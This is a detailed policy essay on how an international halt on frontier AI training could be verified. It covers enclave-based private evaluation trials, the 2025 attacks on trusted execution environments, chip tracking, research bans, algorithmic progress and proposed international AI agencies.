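Inspecting training data poses the most direct risk to the people whose records it contains. Under the MIRI draft, staff of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, could examine the data of any monitored training run. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that this access would be logged and supervised, and that staff might have to read the data in person at a secure facility. These precautions would make a medical record harder to copy, but an inspector could still read it. Scher and colleagues want verification methods to keep user data and military secrets from the agency, and to be narrow in scope "when possible". This is much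 weaker than a promise to reveal nothing about users.

One rule in the draft bears almost directly on companies' trade secrets. It would limit monitored runs to training methods on an approved list, so someone would have to find out which methods a developer was using. A program in a secure enclave might do this privately, but it would have to recognise approved methods in code that each company writes differently and detect anything new that a developer had added.

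States also worry about what inspectors could learn without seeing the content of their computations. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the evidence a state needs to show to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. They call this the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. Hashes could hide what an intelligence agency was computing, but the electricity meter would still show that its data centre had become unusually busy before a military operation.

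If AI systems became able to do dangerous research themselves, users would face closer monitoring. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden work. AI companies already scan some conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, and inspectors looking for forbidden AI research would need to scan conversations in a similar way. A power meter would not be enough, because harmless and dangerous questions can look alike from outside the building.

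### Trials of mutually private evaluation

OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic ran the best-known trial in 2024. They wanted to find out whether two organisations could test a model together while one kept the model secret and the other kept the test secret. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that each organisation kept its material on its own server and offered a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test program. Both organisations read and approved it, and could check the enclave's attestation. The real model and questions then travelled over encrypted connections to an enclave on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

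The procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. In place of real secrets, the trial used five rows of a biology dataset and GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released years earlier. The researcher could also see the model's entire architecture. The report on the trial warned that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips might leak information about a model, and left this problem to future research.

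A test with five rows of data cannot support Harack's claim that the approach "could be applied at scale today". OpenMined was later more modest, saying in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial gave useful feedback but did not protect anyone's actual confidential material.

In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, outside testers examined Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unpublished questions on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own questions about harmful content. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the testers could not see the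 model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how each side could also hide parts of its code. The owner blacks out the sensitive passages, and software checks that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The testers therefore don't need to read the hidden code to know that it cannot copy their questions.

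This did not fully work for Gemini. The model depended on some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so the testers could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the enclave's software to confirm that it matched the published source. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the company that owned the model and ran the cloud also helped to certify that the cloud was working properly.

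Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together against the user. Partners with contracts and reputations to protect can accept that condition, but it is a large assumption in a treaty between rival states. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that Washington could not compel an American cloud company and an American chipmaker to cooperate. A Chinese operator using American chips would worry that the manufacturer had left a backdoor in them.

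The trial shows that computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The enclave slows the work by less than 5 percent, while legal agreements and code review take up most of the effort. Larger models will need many connected enclaves, which the researchers plan to try next. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluation and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

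Both trials showed that outsiders can test a finished model without seeing it, which would help with models that a developer declares. Neither trial checked a training run, and a halt also depends on finding the models that a developer doesn't declare. The power measurements are more relevant to that problem, and researchers have made them on real chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, like Gargiulo and Kulp's study, used an H200, but each study measured a single chip, and a frontier developer has thousands.

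### The enclave failures of 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on secure enclaves, which are also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the attack is cheap and defeats the latest enclave protections from the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on machines with older memory.

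Nvidia's AI chips were exposed because of the processors beside them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, explains that an H100 relies on a trusted Intel or AMD processor in the same machine. The researchers told SecurityWeek that breaking the processor's protection also let them break the attestation of Nvidia's chips.

Intel and AMD answered that they do not claim that their products resist attackers with physical access. SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix. CyberInsider, however, writes that all three companies, which the researchers had notified between April and August 2025, acknowledged the findings and were reportedly considering countermeasures.

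The manufacturers' position makes sense for ordinary customers, since a cloud company that broke into its own machines would soon lose its customers. But in a halt agreement, the party under inspection owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the operating system. It could use a stolen key to sign a false statement that its chips were running approved software. The failure also affects privacy, because whoever holds a machine could read material that others had placed in its enclave.

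Trask, Messing and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. The 2025 results make that hard to accept as a general rule. The Gemini trial combined an H100 with one of the Intel protections that TEE.fail had defeated, although nothing suggests anyone attacked the trial.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites two further weaknesses reported by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Manufacturers build some cryptographic methods into the hardware, so if one became obsolete, owners would have to replace the chips. Enclaves can also leak information through their power use and timing. The survey concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them to enforce rules.

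### Seals, layers and jointly trusted devices

Designers of verification systems answer, first, that inspectors should not rely on a chip's signature alone. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers, argues that since the 2025 attacks, outsiders can no longer tell from a valid attestation whether anyone has tampered with the machine. It proposes a separate signed statement about who has custody of the hardware and how they protect it.

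In a data centre, this would mean sealed cases, cameras and guards. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses similar measures for nuclear inspections, and Scher and colleagues report that it has installed more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Such measures would make attacking an enclave much riskier, but they would also put inspectors and cameras back into buildings that the hardware was supposed to keep private.

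A second answer, from Baker and colleagues, is to use six largely independent layers of verification. One layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. Two use external devices, namely network taps and sensors for signals such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each full layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so inspectors could still do their work after a failure like the one in October 2025.

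Adding verification layers improves detection but increases the risk of leaks, because a violator must evade every layer while a leak from any one can expose a secret. Suppose three independent layers each have a 10 percent chance of missing a violation and a 10 percent chance of leaking a secret. The chance that all three miss the violation is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, while the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any set of independent layers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They propose restricting what the taps and sensors can do and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

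They would also limit confidential verification to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. This limit exempts universities and small firms, but it fits Aguirre's high caps much better than MIRI's low ones. MIRI's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand H100s at full speed would complete in about 12 days.

The third answer is to build devices that both sides trust, such as the simple network devices and the jointly guarded data centre of the Oxford Martin design. This deals with the suspicion of American manufacturers better than any improvement to Nvidia's enclaves could, but it is unfinished. Baker and colleagues say engineers still need a dependable way to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design, and software that can check from the traffic between chips whether a cluster did only the work its operator declared.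 They expect that a determined state could probably get around both the built-in features and the external devices until there is substantial progress on such problems.

### Time and money

Most estimates put the time required at several years. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used. But they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG, the guarantee processor that sits beside an AI chip, in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

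Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, which estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could resist covert cheating by a competent state. Replacing the world's chips with secure ones might then take another four years. MIRI thinks owners could modify existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. The total would be three to seven years for modified chips and six to nine for new ones. Less secure versions might be ready within months. When MIRI published its draft in November 2025, more than a year after the study, it knew of no significant progress.

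Cost estimates are scarcer and cover only parts of the system. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year, $10.9 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy for OpenMined's work on enclaves, enough to buy about 350 H100s at 2025 prices. The grant pays for research on testing models privately, and equipping the world's data centres would be a far larger project. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for their network gateway also covers only a demonstration model.

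These delays matter because an agreement might have to start in an emergency. Amodei warned in September 2026 of catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months, sooner than almost any of the secure hardware could be ready. The MIRI draft provides for this by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. A halt that began soon would therefore be most intrusive in its first years, and the privacy its advocates promise would come later, if the engineering succeeded.

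### Lighter inspection for armies and intelligence agencies

Military and intelligence data centres would get more privacy from the start. The MIRI draft allows the Coalition Technical Body to adapt its methods to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. At sensitive sites, foreign inspectors might have less physical access, follow stricter security procedures and rely more on automated methods. They would still have to establish that nobody was doing forbidden AI work there.

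Scher and colleagues give the practical reason that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that governments are more likely to sign an agreement that accommodates them. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a partial precedent. It let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories without entering the vehicles or the factories. At a data centre, inspectors could similarly measure electricity, heat and network traffic from outside. But the draft's commentary says such measurements give only "some clues", and that reasonable assurance would probably also require cameras, inspectors or mechanisms on the chips.

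The exception therefore relies most on automated verification at the sites where a state could most easily hide a forbidden project. These sites have guards, secret budgets and staff used to keeping secrets, and their owners are among the few organisations with the skill to defeat an enclave. A general might not find automation any less invasive, because the draft's list of possible methods includes a mechanism that would let the agreement's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance.

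The exception also treats institutions in the same country unequally. A hospital that trained a medium-sized model might have to let foreign staff examine its patients' records, while an intelligence agency could refuse them entry. Defenders of the draft can reply that a leak of military secrets could start a war. That may justify extra protection for the agency, but the patients' records would still lack that protection.

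Whether the agreement seems fair to each country depends partly on who decides which sites count as sensitive. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if members saw them as unfair. An earlier version of the text, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, added that the danger would be greatest if the decision making was "unbalanced". The later draft omits that warning, although the decision making it proposes is fairly unbalanced. According to MIRI, the Executive Council acts by unanimous consent, approves short-notice inspections and can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States and China could apparently each block closer inspection of their own military sites. India or Brazil could ask for the same treatment but, without a seat on the council, could not insist on it.

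## Monitoring beyond the chip: research, small clusters and falling thresholds

Inspectors can use attestation, power meters and network gateways to monitor what a chip is doing once they know where it is. These tools cannot find undeclared chips or stop somebody from inventing a way to train models with less compute. For both problems, the MIRI draft relies on older methods, such as sales records, interviews, informants and intelligence agencies. These methods collect information about people as well as machines, and cryptography does little to limit what they reveal.

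### Finding the chips

Every government would search its own territory for clusters above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Other members would then have to satisfy themselves that it had not overlooked any or hidden any. Hiding is the harder problem, because a government with a secret project could steer its own search away from it. Scher and colleagues also think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Their draft combines about a dozen methods of search, including these:

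| Method | Whom it watches | Cluster sizes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Companies, universities and individuals who own clusters | All sizes |
| Sales and supply records | Chipmakers, dealers and their customers | All sizes, but best above 1,000 chips |
| Satellites | Governments and owners of large buildings | 10,000 chips or more, sometimes 1,000 |
| Power monitoring | Heavy users of electricity | 10,000 chips or more |
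| Interviews | Builders, cooling technicians, hardware sellers, researchers | 100 chips or more |
| Stings and black-market monitoring | Private buyers and sellers, smugglers, repair shops | Mainly 100 chips or fewer |
| Whistleblowers | Employers and governments, through their own staff | All sizes |
| Challenge inspections | Anyone at a suspected site | All sizes |

Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had secretly converted one into a data centre. But 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, and finding a cluster that small depends on owners, dealers and informants.

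Scher and colleagues expect to have clusters above 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's own 120-day deadline for registering every cluster. Most of the world's AI chips sit in a few large facilities, so the early stages would deal with most of the danger. The later stages would cover the fewest chips but disturb the most people, with sting operations against private sellers and questions to universities and start-ups about old purchases.

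Any member could request a challenge inspection of a site it suspected. If the Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. The United States and China could each veto an inspection in its own territory.

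That makes informants more important. The draft would void any nondisclosure agreement that blocked a report, forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and require members to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues suggest that national leaders describe reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. They also note that paying informants might look like paying citizens to betray their country. Intelligence agencies would do much of the remaining monitoring. Members would promise not to obstruct one another's satellites and signals interception, and the draft encourages them to spy on countries that don't join.

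### The ban on research

A cap on FLOP holds back only one source of progress. Better methods can make a model more capable without a single extra operation, so the draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training over scattered sites, or for getting round the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
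- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Scher and colleagues expect that, without a ban, steady improvements would keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. They are especially concerned about sudden jumps, which might come with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Someone might also find a different approach to AI that needs far less compute from the start, so the draft lets officials extend the restrictions beyond machine learning.

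A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Member governments would have to monitor "Controlled" research and prevent "Banned" research. They also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, or let anyone in their territory carry it out. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain legal if it did not advance general AI abilities.

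For universities, this limits speech as well as experiments. The article has no academic exemption, and much machine learning research aims to get better results from the same data and compute. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could also redraw the boundary of the ban at once, for 30 days, or longer if the Executive Council approved. A doctoral student might start a lawful project and have to abandon it the following week. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and say that the ban might have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

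How broad research monitoring would need to be depends partly on where progress comes from. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from successive years. In runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better models reduced it only 3.7-fold. If larger runs behave the same way, a ban limited to algorithms would miss most of the progress. The draft's definition of training methods also covers selecting and generating data, so inspectors might have to monitor people who filter web pages.

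Nuclear secrecy is the nearest precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of atomic weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even when a private citizen works it out. Courts have not settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled it. Cryptography is a less encouraging example. Until 1996, the United States used arms-export rules to hold back the private development and use of cryptography, which people now rely on every time they pay online.

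### Interviews and embedded auditors

Each country would need an agency that kept in touch with researchers working close to restricted topics and punished those who worked on the topics themselves. American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers, as well as people who had worked on restricted topics in the past, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interview. Inspectors would also track where these people worked. Both governments could station auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies.

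The number of people involved could be small. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project. They might not notice a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers, and finding such people would mean watching many others who had done nothing wrong.

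Under the draft, these people would get only limited confidentiality. Reports on researchers would go to the Executive Council, "keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible". But another article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Confidentiality would therefore protect a researcher or company from others, but offer little protection from the two governments best able to exploit the information.

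A voluntary review in 2026 ran into a milder version of this problem. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI had accelerated research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the reviewers could publish their main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, since releasing it could help other developers move faster. Auditors checking a research ban would need to see similar material. Under the draft they would work for rival governments, whereas METR had Anthropic's consent.

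Interviews also work only if the researchers are human. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Inspectors can't interview a swarm of AI agents or check who employs it, so they would have to monitor inference instead.

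### What sixteen chips can do

The research ban matters so much because of the clusters that the draft leaves alone. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so they fall well short of their peak speed. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100, 16 chips together perform

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

They would need about 18 days to reach the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP. The banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times higher and would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate a week and two years, respectively, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast, and a somewhat higher rate of use.

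Better algorithms shorten these times. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the 16 chips could match the original five-year run in

5 years ÷ *g*^*t*

At a sixfold improvement each year, two years of progress cut the time by a factor of 36, to about 50 days. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
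|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 904 days | 452 days | 226 days |
| Threefold | 603 days | 201 days | 67 days |
| Sixfold | 301 days | 50 days | 8 days |
| Tenfold | 181 days | 18 days | 2 days |

The legal thresholds would become outdated at the same rate. After two years of sixfold annual progress, a developer could match the capabilities of a model at the ban's threshold with about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, which the draft allows with inspectors' approval. Seven months later, it would take less than 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not have to tell anyone.

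### The current rate of progress

Most published estimates are lower than sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several of them. In one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. Another, based on the falling price of running open models, is 3.2-fold, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold.

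The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale of ability. When the researchers directly compared pairs of models with similar abilities, they found yearly savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. They consider this check quite unreliable because they had few pairs.

Progress since early 2026 looks faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined data from 13 OpenAI models on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They found that log-perplexity had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce perplexity, so this does not imply a sevenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency. Still, averages from before 2024 are a poor guide to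 the present.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still occupy 16 H100s for about 500 years. But if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the same chips could match the results of that run in about one year of training after three and a half years of progress. At a threefold yearly rate, reaching that point would take between five and six years.

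In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both points are reasonable, since the figure makes the margin smaller than people had thought but does not mean that someone could train a frontier model in a garage.

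Small clusters may also benefit less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with its own results for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the gain could be only about 20-fold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small runs and more in large ones. If the two gains that Patel and Han measured multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. However, 16 chips working for 18 days complete a run a thousand times larger than Patel and Han's and a million times larger than the 10¹⁶ FLOP runs. The shortfall from the average gains should be smaller at that size, though these results do not show by how much.

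All these rates also come from years when companies could experiment freely. They show what would happen to the thresholds if research continued, so they are best used to gauge how much the research ban has to achieve.

### Stopping research or watching smaller machines

Chip limits stay effective only if research stops or monitoring spreads to smaller machines. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than half of one to preserve the original five-year margin. At a threefold annual rate, it would have to fall below two. Scher and colleagues accept that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor these machines and call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable". Their research ban is partly an attempt to protect the privacy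 of ordinary computer owners by monitoring a few thousand specialists instead.

Spreading training over many sites adds to the pressure. Ten unregistered clusters that split a run without losing efficiency would finish it in six months, compared with five years for one cluster. After two years of sixfold annual progress, they would need only five days. The draft forbids owners to combine small clusters for prohibited training and restricts research that would make this practical. But none of the ten sites would have to install a meter or admit inspectors, so the authorities would have to learn of the plan from sales records, an informant or surveillance of communications. This revives the surveillance objection, which secure chips cannot resolve in this case.

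A rival proposal called Plan A would let companies continue to study new algorithms but require them to publish the results. An international consortium would then decide which methods were too dangerous to use. This would restrict academic freedom much less and make it harder for a company to conceal a breakthrough. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the world would build up a stock of powerful techniques that a government or company could adopt almost immediately if it broke the agreement. The agreement would therefore depend more on chip monitoring, while better algorithms would make the chips harder to monitor.

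### The advocates' answer

When Scher and colleagues republished their proposal in July 2026, they still considered it technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that new methods or more capable AI could weaken it. They do not expect the research ban to catch everyone, but most researchers want to obey the law and keep a job, so withdrawing funding and the right to publish should discourage most of them. Governments could also pay former AI developers to do safer work, much as an international centre founded in 1994 employed Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The technical body would test models from declared training runs to see whether methods were still improving, and could lower the thresholds if they were.

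This could plausibly slow research, but a halt lasting decades would need to do more than slow it. If methods still improved by 20 percent a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 38 over two decades. The five-year run would then take about 47 days, slightly less than it would after two years of sixfold annual improvement. A long halt therefore needs either an almost complete ban or thresholds that keep falling.

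Countries outside the agreement are an obvious source of leaks. The MIRI Technical Governance Team answers that most of them would lack the chips to exploit a discovery. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. Non-members might still rent monitored chips in member countries, although members could end that too. A member state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

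The research restrictions would also bar member countries and their citizens from funding, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, and governments would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to uncooperative states. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing, and poorer ones would also get technical help and have part of their costs paid. Countries that refused to join could face bans on their AI services.

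The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that better algorithms in such countries could cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a state with little compute many years. The evidence on scale partly supports that view, since a state that cannot run large experiments would struggle to find and test methods that help only in large runs. The evidence is less reassuring about countries that already have many chips, so the team says those countries must join.

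If a country appeared to be heading for superintelligence, the draft would authorise escalating action against it, from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI hardware. Countries that had never agreed to the research ban could therefore be penalised under it. Their universities might lose foreign funding, colleagues and visiting lecturers, and a mistaken intelligence report about their work could lead to an attack.

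## International agencies that would share access to AI

A country that refused to join MIRI's agreement could lose its supply of AI chips and face sanctions or worse. Members would have to admit inspectors and give up training large models, and their citizens might reasonably ask what they had received in exchange. Advocates of international control usually answer that an agency would share access to AI among its members. The proposed agencies differ in what they would share. An inspectorate would certify that a country had adequate rules, which would allow it to buy advanced chips. A joint laboratory would build AI systems that nobody else was allowed to build and share the results. A shared service would let members use computing power or approved models under supervision.

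### Certified states

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would set safety standards, inspect AI projects and promote access to AI, much as the IAEA polices civil nuclear technology and helps countries use it. Members of the agreement would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

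A country would qualify by regulating its own AI companies. Developers would have to report planned training runs above a threshold (usually 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024), assess the risks beforehand, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them before release. The agency would check compliance with its standards, at first by comparing published documents and monitoring chips remotely, and later by visiting data centres. Once certified, the country could import chips in bulk. It would still have to pay for them, though Belfield also wants the agency to help members with skills and computing infrastructure.

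If the country later broke the rules, exporters would stop selling it new chips until it complied again. Belfield expects this to hurt, because AI chips become outdated too quickly to be worth stockpiling. The penalty could be much harsher if chips needed regularly renewed permission to run, as some FlexHEG designs allow. Belfield discusses this feature as a defence against smuggling, but whoever issued the permissions could also use it to disable chips the country had already bought.

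The countries that control the chip supply would make the final decisions. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and thinks only they need to participate actively in the agreement. A country that lost its certificate could ask for a new assessment, but Belfield describes no court or panel that could overrule the exporters. The agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

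Belfield concedes that critics could call the scheme arrogant and unfair, as they do the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Belfield responds that American export controls already restrict the whole world market, and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access.

This design allows more AI development than the others because a certified country could train frontier models under supervision, which also means it is not a halt. A halt could use the same certification system, but countries would have to ban large training runs to be certified, and they would then buy chips mostly to run existing models.

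The threshold has also become less useful, since reporting rules based on 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026. Belfield had warned that the whole scheme would make much less sense if algorithms improved significantly.

### One laboratory for everyone

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose for its own ban. Cloud companies would enforce the limit in each country. Members would also withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

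The laboratory's researchers would first try to match the capabilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Safety research would therefore determine the order in which members received benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific results first, such as extensions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Copying such results costs almost nothing, so every member could have them. Much later, if the laboratory had built general systems it considered safe, members would share the economic gains. The consortium could withhold future results or profits from a member that broke the rules, but it could not take back discoveries it had already shared.

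How much say a member would have is less clear. Hausenloy and colleagues write that states now on the sidelines could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development". *Taking control* (2023), which includes the same consortium in a broader plan, promises democratic oversight of powerful AI. But the original proposal has no voting rules and no procedure for disputes. It calls for broad participation in the ban but limits the most advanced research to a much smaller group. Candidates for the laboratory would have to pass tests of expertise and security, so a small country that accepted the ban could not be sure of a place there. Even scientists from member countries might not see all the findings, because a method that makes a small model more capable could make a large one dangerous.

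Belfield's version of a joint laboratory is a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. It would train ever larger models, so it would not be part of a halt, but Belfield is unusually frank about who would run it. Possible decision rules include unanimity, one vote for each state, and votes weighted by financial contributions. Belfield expects the United States to reject all of them, because each could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted, and to make the decisions itself after consulting its partners.

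Allies could protest or leave. Belfield thinks the ability to do so would give them some influence, because the project would need Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from places such as France and Scandinavia. A country with none of these to offer would have little influence. Even useful partners can be denied access. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

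In a footnote, Belfield discusses sharing with countries outside the alliance. One argument for doing so is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk from AI. But Belfield observes that many treaties are closer to deals, in which poorer countries offer something, such as genetic resources, in return for a share of the benefits. For AI, they might bargain with training data, or with their ability to prevent misuse that would harm richer countries too. Belfield leaves the terms of such a deal to later research.

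### Shared computing and approved models

Members of a shared service would not have to pay to build anything. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that people could use remotely while its operators monitored how they used it. Belfield describes two ways to share a finished model. Users could send it questions over the internet while its weights stayed in the central data centre. Alternatively, the laboratory could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users. Inspectors would monitor the licence holders for unauthorised copying and dangerous modifications.

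The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to providing such a service during a halt, although most of the hardware would stay in private hands. Members could keep running existing models, and owners who had to move small clusters into a monitored facility could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Members could normally buy AI chips, but the Executive Council would have to unanimously approve each purchase of chipmaking equipment, because a country might build up a chip industry and then leave the agreement.

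The Council could also cap yearly world production of AI chips at roughly the number needed to replace old ones, plus a modest amount for approved uses. The draft has no rule for dividing these chips among countries. A cap based on replacement would tend to preserve the present distribution, since the countries with the most chips also have the most to replace.

The draft also gives members no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. An Indonesian hospital that wanted to use a leading American or Chinese system would still need the company's permission.

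Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. They think most governments will want to join once they understand the danger. The coalition would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions if these incentives were too weak. Members could also own and make AI chips without provoking a response from other states.

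Members could not sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the main processors in ordinary phones and laptops, unless the agreement's technical body approved. Belfield's agreement, by contrast, would control only about one in 400,000 chips. The technical body might approve most sales of ordinary chips, but a country that joined because it feared losing them would be unlikely to see the arrangement as benefit-sharing.

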